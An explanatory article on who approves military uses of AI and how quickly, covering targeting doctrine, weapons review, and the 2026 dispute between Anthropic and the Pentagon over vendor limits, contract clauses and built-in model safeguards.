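# Who should approve each military use of AI, and how quickly

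## What has to be approved before a military uses AI

Armed forces now use artificial intelligence to search surveillance footage, propose targets, plan strikes and guide weapons. Several people have to approve these uses. An official signs a contract, lawyers examine the system, a commander sets rules for its use, and finally someone approves a particular strike. These approvals differ in who gives them, what they cover and how long they take. AI strains the process because it can produce proposals much faster than people are used to approving them.

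The Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that Palantir builds for the US military, shows what the last of these permissions looks like. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that computer-vision models scan live satellite and drone video and put a yellow box around anything that might be a target. When an operator selects the box, the software shows which aircraft or other weapons are near enough to strike and compares them by time, distance and fuel. The operator then picks one and orders the strike, all on one screen. Truthdig's *Palantir’s ‘Workflow’ of AI-Directed Death* quotes a public demonstration in which the Pentagon's AI chief described moving a detection into the targeting workflow as "left click, right click, left click". According to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages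 targets*, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, confirmed in March 2026 that AI tools were supporting the war against Iran and insisted that humans always make the final decision to engage.

So a human does give approval, but how much that approval is worth depends a good deal on what other people approved earlier and on what the operator has time to check.

### From purchase to use

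The buyer and supplier first agree on a contract that defines the product and, with AI, sometimes limits what the buyer may do with it. Anthropic and the Pentagon had a dispute over such terms in 2026, after the company refused to allow "any lawful use" of its Claude models. A contract covers a whole class of uses, usually before anyone knows which cases will come up.

Before a new weapon or method of warfare enters service, it then goes through weapons review, in which lawyers examine whether it would be lawful. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires this of states that have joined the protocol. The United States also applies a Department of Defense directive, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), to autonomous weapons, from design to use in the field. Unless a weapon is exempt, senior officials must review it before development and again before deployment,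 according to the department's own summary. The deputy secretary can waive most of that review "in cases of urgent military need", Breaking Defense reported. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A week later Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that he worried a rushed revision could shorten testing and reduce human judgement over the use of force.

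A system is fielded when a unit receives it and may operate it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the US directive requires training operators and commanders in what the weapon's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions, and an interface that a trained person can readily follow. Reaching this point can take a long time. In November 2026 the Pentagon was trying to reform its historically lengthy approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons, according to Vincent's *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026).

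Next, before anyone approves an attack, governments and senior commanders set rules of engagement for the operation, which define the circumstances in which forces may operate and use their weapons. British forces also work under a targeting directive. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026) explains that this directive defines who or what counts as a target and who may take which decisions. Commanders can delegate many of those decisions, but ministers and senior officials keep the most sensitive ones.

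The last two permissions are approval of the target and the decision to engage it. They can come minutes or weeks apart, and in that time a school bus may stop next to a target that was lawful when it was approved. Both are per-use approvals, meaning permission for a single use, such as one strike or one task given to a model. The earlier permissions allow a military to own a system, field it or use it under certain conditions.

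### How something becomes a target

Militaries organize targeting as a cycle. The version in the Department of Defense's *JP 3-60* (2018), the US manual on joint targeting, has six phases, some of which can run at the same time:

1. The commander sets objectives and priorities and decides who may approve what.
2. Staff identify possible targets, research them and check them. Those that pass go into a ranked list, which the commander approves. Separate lists name places that forces may not strike, or may strike only under restrictions.
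3. Analysts work out which weapons could achieve the desired effect and estimate the harm to civilians.
4. The commander decides, and assigns forces to the targets.
5. Units plan the mission and carry it out.
6. Staff assess what the strike achieved, and the answer feeds the next round.

The Pentagon has since updated its doctrine and foresees a larger role for AI in it, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Russian site Life.ru in *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026). Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, finds that AI is already used in the middle of the cycle, mainly in target development, weapons analysis and mission execution. Software therefore helps to produce the file that the commander reads before deciding in phase 4, and then helps to carry out the order.

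How long the cycle takes depends on the target. Deliberate targeting covers targets that planners have identified and located in advance, often days or weeks ahead. Dynamic targeting covers targets that appear, or that staff locate, during operations, usually within the current 24 hours. The distinction is not always sharp. US planners also keep "on-call" targets, for which they have planned an attack but not set a time, so most of the checking is already done when the target appears. Staff have no file on an unanticipated target. US doctrine requires the same standards of diligence for it, but staff have less time and may know less when they strike.

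In the first 24 hours of the Iran war, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, or at least one every 86 seconds, CSIS reports. That rate doesn't show how long anyone had to decide on a target. Tollast and colleagues attribute the scale of the opening strikes to decades of accumulated data, and planners could have settled many of the targets long before the war. This explanation would be weaker if most of the targets had been dynamic. Armies do want more dynamic targeting, and Britain lists a greater focus on it among the aims of its planned Digital Targeting Web. On scale, Tollast and colleagues report that one European general wants to identify 3,000 targets a day.

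The US manual uses similar terms for two different kinds of target. A time-sensitive target is one that the commander has singled out in advance for immediate attack wherever it appears, because it is dangerous or fleeting. A sensitive target is one that the defence secretary or the president must approve, for example because the strike could kill many civilians or cause a diplomatic crisis. A target can be both, and the manual gives the example of a ballistic missile site where the expected civilian harm exceeds the limits in the rules of engagement. Such a target needs the fastest decision but also requires approval from the highest level.

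### What a reviewer has to judge

Whoever reviews a target applies three duties from the law of armed conflict. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians taking no part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated", in the words of Additional Protocol I. Precautions are the feasible steps an attacker must take to reduce the harm. In Savage's *Q&A with the Pentagon about Battle Damage Assessments*, the Pentagon cites warnings and a change in the timing of an attack as examples, and adds that its own policies are often much stricter than the law.

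Proportionality is the hardest of the three to check, because there is no formula for weighing lives against military advantage. It also depends on what the commander expected, which can be very different from what happened. On 17 March 2017 a US general approved a strike on two snipers on the second floor of a building in Mosul, Iraq. The bomb killed the snipers and set off explosives that Islamic State had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. The general did not know that the civilians were inside, according to military documents that Defense Daily describes; bad weather had kept video surveillance off the building for two days. The investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused the strike had he known, so the right decision about the same bomb and target depended on information about who was in the building.

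Some militaries have tried to quantify part of this judgement with a casualty cut-off value, the expected number of civilian deaths above which a strike must go to a higher authority (US forces called it the non-combatant casualty cut-off value). If the value is five, a commander who expects three deaths may decide alone, but one who expects eight must ask. The value determines only who decides, so a strike below it can still be unlawful, since three deaths can be excessive if the military gain is trivial.

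The value varied with the war and the target. It was 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Peter Gersten, a retired US officer who helped to run the later campaign against Islamic State, told Defense Daily that Osama bin Laden would have carried a value of 30 and a low-level commander typically zero. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch supported using the number because it made commanders discuss which casualties were acceptable. Dorsey sees a danger that a fixed figure turns a case-by-case judgement into arithmetic, and thinks that AI will make this worse. The Pentagon dropped the values from its doctrine in 2018 as neither effective nor useful. But the defence secretary or the president still decides on strikes where the expected civilian harm exceeds the criteria for a region.

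### Three kinds of AI, three kinds of approval

A decision-support system, such as Maven, is software that proposes or ranks targets or actions for a human to accept or reject. Approval here means a person's decision on each proposal, which is why regulators long gave these systems less attention than weapons. But the software selects which proposals the person sees. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) point out in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* that international debate has concentrated on the weapon itself, although software used earlier in the process may have more influence on who dies.

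An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. No one approves each target, so approval has to come before activation and cover where the weapon may be used, for how long, and against what kind of object. States have not agreed on a definition, as the Congressional Research Service notes, and these weapons are becoming hard to distinguish from decision-support systems. Tollast and colleagues describe a drone that investigates something a satellite has detected and instantly passes the coordinates to an artillery unit, with no human involved. Each component might look like a sensor or office software to its buyer. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain as a weapon system.

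General language models, the technology behind chatbots, fit neither category well because a military buys them for more than one job. According to CSIS, the tools inside Maven that run on such models let users query their own documents, build assistants and search policy on sharing intelligence with allies. A former technology chief of the programme described using the models to interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. The same model could summarize a report and help to choose a strike option, and permission to have it on a classified network reveals very little about either task. It is also unclear whether one use means a single prompt, the whole job that an assistant carries out, or the strike that its answer eventually informs.

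### How long an answer takes, and how long it is worth having

Approval latency is the time from a request for permission to the answer. It is the sum of waiting time and review time, which can be very unequal. If a lawyer needs five minutes for each case and eleven cases are already in the queue, the twelfth waits 55 minutes for a five-minute review, so its latency is an hour.

The decision window is the time before a target is lost or a threat arrives. An approval is useful only if it comes within that window. An hour's wait for approval has the same effect as a refusal if the target is a missile launcher about to drive into a tunnel, but it hardly matters if the target is a headquarters building that will still be there next month.

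A quick answer does not always solve the problem, though. On 7 October 2001, the first day of the US war in Afghanistan, an armed drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar leaving his house in Kandahar. Gersten, who headed the drone operations cell, told Defense Daily that a military lawyer in Florida forbade the strike because four people were with Omar and might be civilians. Gersten's team was sure that they were bodyguards but could not prove it. Omar drove off and they lost him. This is one participant's account, and he was plainly frustrated. The lawyer answered in time, but there was not enough time to find out who the four people were. Some months later, US Central Command held a conference to set casualty numbers in advance, partly so that commanders could settle such arguments on the spot.

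How long approval takes also depends on how much time is available. In the campaign against Islamic State, Gersten sometimes needed permission to exceed the cut-off value, and woke the head of Central Command at night to ask for it. By Gersten's account, the general agreed every time. When there was time for a discussion, it took hours.

### Where the check could sit

A military's use of AI can be checked in three main ways. Under vendor sign-off, the company that supplies the system checks its use through contract terms, refusals built into the model, monitoring or case-by-case exceptions. Under in-house legal review, lawyers in the armed forces or the defence ministry check the use and advise the commander or official who decides. Under a pre-authorized use envelope, a commander or ministry approves limits in advance on the type of target, the area, the time and the expected civilian harm,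 and uses within those limits need no further approval.

A military can combine several kinds of approval. Its lawyers might review the limits on an AI system's use before a commander signs them, the supplier might rule out a few uses in the contract, and a human might decide separately on any strike that falls outside the limits the commander signed.

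## The case for a check held by the vendor

A company that supplies AI to a military can refuse to support some uses of its product. Anthropic did so in February 2026, when the Pentagon demanded that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, explained why it excluded mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Such weapons "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both the choice of target and the attack. The armed forces and intelligence agencies already used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, and Anthropic was happy for that to continue.

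### Why a supplier might be the right one to refuse

Amodei objects to fully autonomous weapons because today's best models are too unreliable to run them and the safeguards they would need don't exist yet. Amodei does not oppose autonomy on principle, and thinks that partially autonomous weapons are helping to defend Ukraine and that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical" to American defence one day. Anthropic says it offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, but the Pentagon did not accept. On this reasoning, the exclusion should end once the models are good enough, and the company that builds them is well placed to know when that is.

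The Pentagon seems to accept part of this. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of documents from the department's 2025 deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. In these documents, the Pentagon asks the companies to forecast the risks of their own future models because AI labs "have advanced risk forecasting tradecraft". Some employees of Google and OpenAI, Anthropic's rivals, share its worry. They told a California court that lethal autonomous weapons without human oversight pose several risks, according to *OpenAI, Google Workers Back Anthropic In DOD Usage Feud* (Briseño, 2026).

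Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that the labs' forecasts have been light on evidence and tend to stress speculative dangers that suit the labs. Khlaaf sees a conflict of interest in letting companies report the risks of their own products. That is a good reason to distrust a supplier that vouches for its product, but a weaker reason to distrust one that turns down work because the product isn't good enough, since that costs the supplier money. Still, knowing a model well doesn't mean knowing the weapon that someone wants to put it in, and Anthropic has no special knowledge of weapons.

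Amodei thinks that where mass surveillance with AI is legal, it is only because lawmakers have not yet reacted to what AI can do. US agencies can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can automatically combine them into a full picture of anyone's life, across a whole population. A rule of "any lawful use" would allow this until the law changes.

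This argument depends on the company being outside the chain of command, since an AI company has no particular expertise in civil liberties. A supplier can decline to take part in a lawful programme it thinks is a bad idea. A military lawyer with the same view can say so but can't forbid the programme, and an officer who refuses a lawful order can face punishment.

Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, replied in February that the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, told Pirate Wires that surveillance was "not our business", but did not deny wanting autonomous weapons. So the dispute over surveillance was mainly about whether to put a limit in writing, while the dispute over weapons was also about the limit itself.

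Neither exclusion covers the military use of Claude that has attracted the most attention. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Claude was generating proposed targets for the Iran campaign inside the Maven Smart System. Anthropic's terms allow this as decision support, as long as a human decides on each proposal. Anthropic, though the strictest supplier, had therefore left targeting decisions of this kind to the armed forces.

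### Did Anthropic want a say in individual operations?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, makes military decisions, and that the company had "never raised objections to particular military operations" or tried to limit its technology "in an ad hoc manner". By his account, the vendor check covers two classes of use that both sides know in advance, and nobody asks Anthropic to approve individual strikes.

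Officials had reasons to doubt this. One came from the aftermath of the US raid in January 2026 that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic employee asked Palantir, through which the military was using Claude, what part the model had played. A senior Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and told the Pentagon, according to Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*. Anthropic denied expressing any concern. A question after the event is much weaker than a veto, but a military customer would understandably dislike it.

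The other reason was a conversation that Albergotti dates to early December 2025. Michael asked Amodei whether Anthropic would refuse to help, because of its ban on autonomous weapons, if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and its models could stop them. Amodei's answer outraged Michael. People familiar with the administration's side say Amodei told him that the Pentagon should contact Anthropic during the attack and check.

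People familiar with Anthropic's side say the company offered to exempt missile defence from the ban. A spokesman called the officials' account "patently false" and said that every version of the contract wording Anthropic proposed would have allowed missile defence "and similar uses". Amodei told Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth again on 24 February that the Pentagon could use Claude to automate missile defence.

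*The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, a Washington Post story carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer, differs in some details. The weapon is an intercontinental ballistic missile, and the meeting takes place in January. A defence official paraphrased Amodei's reply as "You could call us and we'd work it out", but Anthropic denies that he gave that answer. The officials in both stories are anonymous and could be the same people, so the second story adds less confirmation than it seems to.

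The two sides are describing different designs. In the officials' version, Anthropic would have to approve each use. Someone at the company with the authority to decide and the right security clearance would have to answer the phone and make a decision within minutes or seconds. The call would use up scarce time, and it's hard to see what it would achieve, since the company couldn't check the officer's report of incoming missiles or add any information to it.

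In Anthropic's version, the two sides settle the matter in a contract negotiation months earlier, so nobody calls anyone when the missiles come. This is a small pre-authorized use envelope, which the supplier helps write. Its boundary is hard to draw. "Missile defence and similar uses" plainly covers shooting down a missile in flight, but it is unclear whether it covers bombing the launcher before it fires. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic* that Michael rejected a distinction between defensive and offensive weapons in emails to Amodei, which a court released on 30 June 2026, and called the company's guardrails unworkable.

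A Pentagon official told Albergotti, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." That objection seems decisive if an officer would have to phone the vendor during an attack. It's much weaker if the contract already contains an exemption, because the officer then has nothing to ask for. When Michael explained to Pirate Wires why the Pentagon needs autonomy, his example was Golden Dome, a planned missile shield that would be partly in space. Anthropic says it had offered to allow missile defence. The objection is still strong for uses that nobody foresaw when writing the contract. Amodei may have offered the exemption and also said "call us" about cases like these, in which case both accounts would be partly right.

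### How a supplier can step in

**Renegotiating the contract** is usually the slowest method. It can rule out a whole class of uses in advance, but it does nothing about a use already under way. Anthropic and the Pentagon argued for about three months without agreeing. Fortune (2026) reported that in March Amodei was still describing productive talks about serving the department within "our two narrow exceptions", while Michael announced that there was no active negotiation. Renegotiation can go faster when a company is under pressure. OpenAI published terms for a classified deal on 28 February and had tightened the wording on surveillance by 2 March, after a public backlash.

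A supplier can also withdraw from a project. Google told the government on 11 February 2026 that it was pulling out of a Pentagon drone-swarm programme. It officially cited a lack of resources, but records that Bloomberg reviewed show that the decision followed an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web. Withdrawing keeps one company's technology out of a project but may not stop the project. After about 4,000 Google employees protested in 2018 against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video, Google let the contract expire and Palantir took over the work.

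**A case-by-case exception** lets the supplier permit, on request, something the contract otherwise forbids. It can stop a particular use before it happens, if the user waits for the answer. A week's wait might be tolerable for a data-analysis project starting next month, but any tactical use would run into the same problems as the missile phone call.

**Monitoring by cleared staff** means that the supplier's security-cleared employees work alongside users or review what they do. OpenAI promises engineers on site and safety researchers "in the loop". An employee in the room might catch a bad use before it starts, while one who reads the records the next day can only report it, which could still prevent a repeat. It is unclear whether either could stop a use. The Intercept reports that the contract documents describe the engineers' job as helping government staff install and use the system,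 including at combatant commands. The government blacked out the entire section headed "System Oversight". Tillipman recounts that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions".

Classifiers are programs that scan a model's inputs and outputs and flag or block what the supplier has forbidden. They can stop a single request before the user sees an answer, and the supplier can update them when it discovers a new kind of misuse. This works only while the supplier controls the computers, which is why OpenAI insists on running its models in the cloud. The company adds that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device. That argument is persuasive for a drone that has lost its radio link, but less so for one that can receive targets from a data centre. Classifiers also process only text or images, so a request to rank twelve buildings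 by importance might look much the same whether it comes from a relief planner or a bombing planner.

**Refusals trained into the model** act fastest and need no connection to the supplier. The consumer version of ChatGPT, for example, declines to help prioritize targets for drone strikes. Anthropic enforced its own limits through safeguards built into Claude as well as through its contract, according to Fortune (2026). Such safeguards matter because, as the company told a court, it can't see its models and has no "kill switch" once the Pentagon has deployed them, Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported. But the model can't verify who is asking or whether the facts in the request are true, so it may block a legitimate task or help with a forbidden one worded innocently. The supplier then has to correct the model, and the customer has to install the new version.

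The methods fast enough for combat therefore use the least information about the situation. A classifier processes a few lines of text in a moment, whereas a negotiator has weeks to consider the implications of a use.

### What the contracts contain

The blogger thezvi writes in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that Anthropic's earlier Pentagon contract had no clause allowing all lawful uses, and that such clauses are unusual in defence contracts. The Pentagon asked for one later, after an AI strategy memo in January 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google then ended up with very different positions. OpenAI published part of its agreement in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The Information reported Google's terms in a story that Reuters could not verify, but a source confirmed the deal itself to Axios (*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026).

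| | Anthropic (terms it sought) | OpenAI (February–March 2026) | Google (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | Uses outside two exclusions | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" |
| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons, even lawful ones; missile defence exempt | No independent control of weapons where law or department policy requires human control | System "should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight; includes target selection |
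| Domestic surveillance | No mass surveillance, even if lawful | No intentional surveillance of US persons, including with purchased data | System "should not be used for" mass surveillance, in the same sentence as weapons |
| Technical safeguards | Built into the model | OpenAI keeps "full discretion" | Google adjusts them at the government's request |

Anthropic's exclusions would have applied even to uses the government was sure were legal. OpenAI's limit on weapons mostly follows the government's own rules, since the published clause requires human control only where law or policy does. Restating the law in a contract still has some value. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement lawyer at George Washington University, explains in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* that OpenAI generally couldn't sue over other people's constitutional rights, but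 it could complain that the government had broken a promise to the company.

OpenAI also maintains that its contract fixes these laws and policies as they stood at signing, so loosening them later would not loosen the contract. Tillipman finds only limited support for this in the published text. The contract cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by its date, 25 January 2023, which supports OpenAI's reading but doesn't settle the question. The question now matters in practice because the president ordered a revision of that directive in June 2026.

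The wording on surveillance changed after hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter backing Anthropic and some users boycotted ChatGPT. The amended text covers "commercially acquired" personal data, a gap in the law that Amodei had complained about. This is decent evidence for the vendor check, because public pressure on a company closed the gap in days, at least on paper, when Congress had left it open. But the ban covers only surveillance conducted "intentionally". Tillipman warns that the Pentagon could call information about particular Americans a by-product of a wider task.

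Google's clause mentions target selection, which the published OpenAI clause does not, but its "should not" is weaker than "shall not". eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* reports that the contract also gives Google no right "to control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called it "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios. In the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, a Google spokesperson said the company supports government work in areas such as logistics, cybersecurity and fleet maintenance. The contract permits a much wider range of uses.

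### Why a contract acts too late

If the Pentagon uses a model in a way that the supplier believes the contract forbids, ordinary federal procurement rules usually require the supplier to keep working and make a claim afterwards. If it wins, it normally gets money. The dispute may take months or years, as Tillipman points out, and in the meantime the government acts on its own reading of the contract. A strike or a surveillance programme would be long over before the dispute was settled.

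The AI deals may give suppliers even less to rely on. The 2025 agreements were "other transactions", prototype deals that fall outside the main procurement rules and the usual disputes law, so a supplier has whatever remedies it negotiated. If its model reaches the military through another company's platform, as Claude did through Palantir's, some of the terms may be in a separate commercial contract between the two companies.

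OpenAI points out that it could terminate its agreement if the government broke the terms. Termination would withdraw the model from every user, including those who had done nothing wrong, and would come only after the use that prompted it. It also might not work. The Washington Post reported that if Anthropic told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would use government powers to keep Claude until a replacement was ready.

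Tillipman therefore thinks that the most meaningful protection may be OpenAI's "safety stack", the company's name for the safeguards it runs around its models. A classifier can block a request when someone makes it, which no lawsuit can do. But OpenAI claims full discretion over its safeguards, while the Pentagon has a contract for all lawful purposes, and the published terms don't settle which prevails if the safety stack blocks something lawful. The January memo suggests that the Pentagon would want lawful use to prevail, since it tells the department to use models free from supplier policies that may limit lawful military applications. Altman told staff that good models would encourage the government to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them", which means the safeguard depends on the Pentagon's willingness to tolerate it.

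### The clause on refusals

One document suggests that the Pentagon also wanted to negotiate over refusals. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a version of the contract that the outlet obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. Under this version, OpenAI was to deliver, among other things, "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". Both sides signed a separate document on 6 February 2026 that records OpenAI's agreement to an expanded contract with the same version number.

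OpenAI denies that the clause is in force. Its spokesman said the document was an early draft from the department, and that OpenAI rejected the wording, which is not in the signed agreement. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase appears in no active contract with the company. The government's lawyer first confirmed to The Intercept that this was the signed version, but withdrew the confirmation within hours, after reporters had contacted OpenAI. Days later the lawyer said it was not the final version. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was labeled a draft. Neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon has given the outlet the full final text. In the version of 27 February, which covers classified networks, the section with the same heading is entirely blacked out.

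So it remains uncertain what OpenAI signed. But OpenAI says in its defence that the Pentagon proposed the clause, which means the department did ask for models that rarely refuse. Khlaaf believes the phrase probably means few safeguards or none. A milder reading is possible, because an air force needs a chatbot that will discuss air strikes, and any military version has to refuse less than the public one. A low overall refusal rate doesn't show which requests a model still refuses, which is what matters. A model that refuses one request in ten thousand could be refusing every request to run a weapon by itself, or it could be refusing at random.

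### Should a company decide how a war is fought?

The main objection to a vendor-held check is that a private company should not decide how a country fights. Michael warned that no private firm should be able to dictate the military's options, according to Lazarus (2026), in *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official*, and accused Amodei of wanting to "personally control the US Military". A calmer version of the objection is that voters can remove a president who wages war badly but not the head of an AI company. People who distrust the Pentagon make a similar point. Khlaaf told The Intercept that companies now make determinations in warfare, including the design of guardrails, that are "ultimately state obligations". Tillipman wants Congress and the courts to answer these questions, because a contract binds only its signatories, who can renegotiate it without a public debate.

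Anthropic replies that it was never trying to run the war. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon may choose contractors who share its views, and promised to help with a smooth transition if it dropped Anthropic. On this view a supplier decides only what it will sell, which is a fairly ordinary position in procurement law. Washington Technology's article explains that when the government buys commercial software, the seller's usage policy is the normal starting point, and the government has to negotiate if it wants wider rights. Anthropic can also argue that Congress has not written the rules its critics would prefer, and that somebody has to decide what its model does until Congress writes them.

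The reply works best when the customer can go elsewhere. In February 2026 the Pentagon couldn't easily do so, because Claude was one of the few models available on classified networks. A refusal by the only available supplier comes close to a veto, whatever the supplier intends. The Pentagon reacted by blacklisting Anthropic. A federal judge ruled the blacklisting unlawful in August, according to court reporting quoted in CDR Salamander's *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (2026). But an appeals court upheld the blacklisting in September, as Defense News reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

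When more suppliers compete, one supplier's refusal is easier to defend but less likely to stop a military use of AI. On 27 February, Altman publicly backed Anthropic and suggested that most of the AI field shared its red lines, according to OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026). OpenAI signed its own classified deal the same day. Altman later told staff that at least one competitor, presumably xAI, would effectively tell the government, "We'll do whatever you want." The Pentagon's technology chief said that 90% of its classified AI workload had moved away from Anthropic by September, according to Constantin's *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026).

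## The case for review inside the armed forces

The Pentagon already employs people to decide how the armed forces may use weapons and software, and its main argument against Anthropic was that this decision belongs to them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", would determine the destiny of the armed forces, according to The Daily Wire's *Are Biden-Era AI Ties Behind Pentagon Showdown in Trump’s War Department?*.

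### Why officials should decide

*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, the White House's June 2026 order on military AI, describes an "unbroken chain of command and accountability" that runs from elections through civilian and military leaders to the people who carry out a mission. A superior can remove a commander who orders a bad strike, and the person at the top of the chain answers to voters.

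The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, says in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* that operational control "can’t rest with a private permission structure". After a judge ruled against the blacklisting of Anthropic in August, the institute's Joel Thayer (2026) accepted in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may decline the government's business, but objected to a vendor selling a critical tool and then reserving control over lawful uses of it. A commander can't plan around a tool that might stop working, although this matters less if the contract sets the limits in advance.

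An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2026) points out that private companies also supplied radar, jet engines and GPS, and none of them got a veto over military use. The comparison is limited because AI, unlike a jet engine, could be used to compile a file on every citizen. The America First Policy Institute's *In Claude We Trust?* answers that worry by arguing that a company concerned about legal surveillance should take it up with Congress.

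Officials also know more about the case than a supplier does. Whether a truck is a lawful target may depend on an intercepted phone call, which the government can't easily share. Officials carry the legal responsibility too. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, explain that the law of armed conflict puts its duties on states and commanders, who can't hand them over to a technology, however autonomous. A commander who orders an unlawful attack can face a court martial, which is a heavier penalty than losing a customer, as a supplier might for wrongly permitting a use.

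The weakest part of the argument is the claim that these officials answer to courts. American judges hear disputes about contracts and surveillance, but they rarely examine a military strike. In 2010 a federal appeals court refused to consider whether the United States had destroyed a Sudanese medicine factory by mistake in 1998, because it thought the question belonged to the elected branches. Voters seldom learn enough about a classified operation to judge it, so most of the oversight falls to superiors, inspectors and Congress.

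Michael Horowitz, who used to run the Pentagon office that receives requests to approve autonomous weapons, supports keeping humans in the chain of command accountable for AI. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, an article he wrote with Nguyen, he says experts from both parties have argued for this for years. But this accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect checks and balances, and Horowitz doubts that many people trust the current White House to do so.

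### What "any lawful use" leaves to the Pentagon

Hegseth made this position contract policy on 9 January 2026, in the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026). Officials had 180 days, until early July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The president's June order went further, requiring agencies to make sure that no company can disable a system that forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

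The "any lawful use" clause removes the supplier's limits but leaves the Pentagon's own limits in place. Commanders can still forbid lawful actions, and rules of engagement often do. So an official who says "any lawful use" is saying that the armed forces will decide for themselves what to do within the law, not that they will do everything it allows.

Much then depends on who decides what is lawful. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, notes in the article with Horowitz that the June order doesn't settle whether the lab, the executive branch, the courts or Congress decides. In practice the government's own lawyers usually make the first judgement, and in a classified programme theirs may be the only one.

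Reviewers inside the armed forces can give their judgment at two points, when the forces acquire a weapon and when a commander wants to strike a target.

### How a weapon gets approved

Article 36 requires states to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". The United States never ratified the protocol that contains it. Assaad and Dorsey think the duty arguably binds every state as customary law, though other scholars dispute this. The Pentagon's own directives require legal reviews regardless. Its Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), adds a second review by senior officials for some autonomous weapons.

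| | Legal review under Article 36 | US senior review under Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Study, development, acquisition or adoption of a new weapon, means or method of warfare | A new autonomous weapon, or a substantial change to an approved one, unless an exemption applies |
| Who signs | Each state chooses its own reviewers | Before development: the undersecretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding: the same, except that the undersecretary for acquisition replaces the one for research |
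| What they examine | Whether international law would forbid the weapon's use | Room for human judgement, limits on time and area, risk to non-targets, security, testing, training, and whether the legal review is complete |
| Emergencies | No exception | The deputy secretary can waive the review if one of the four officials asks |

Lawyers doing an Article 36 review first check whether any treaty bans that type of weapon, as a treaty does for blinding lasers. They then ask whether the weapon would cause needless suffering, and whether forces can aim it at a military target and limit its effects. They judge it by its normal, expected use, so a rifle passes even though a soldier could shoot a civilian with it.

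The senior review applies to fewer weapons. The Pentagon exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. It also exempts supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed ship by shooting at incoming missiles, which are among the weapons that leave the least time to decide. These exemptions don't clearly cover a shield for an entire country, such as Golden Dome.

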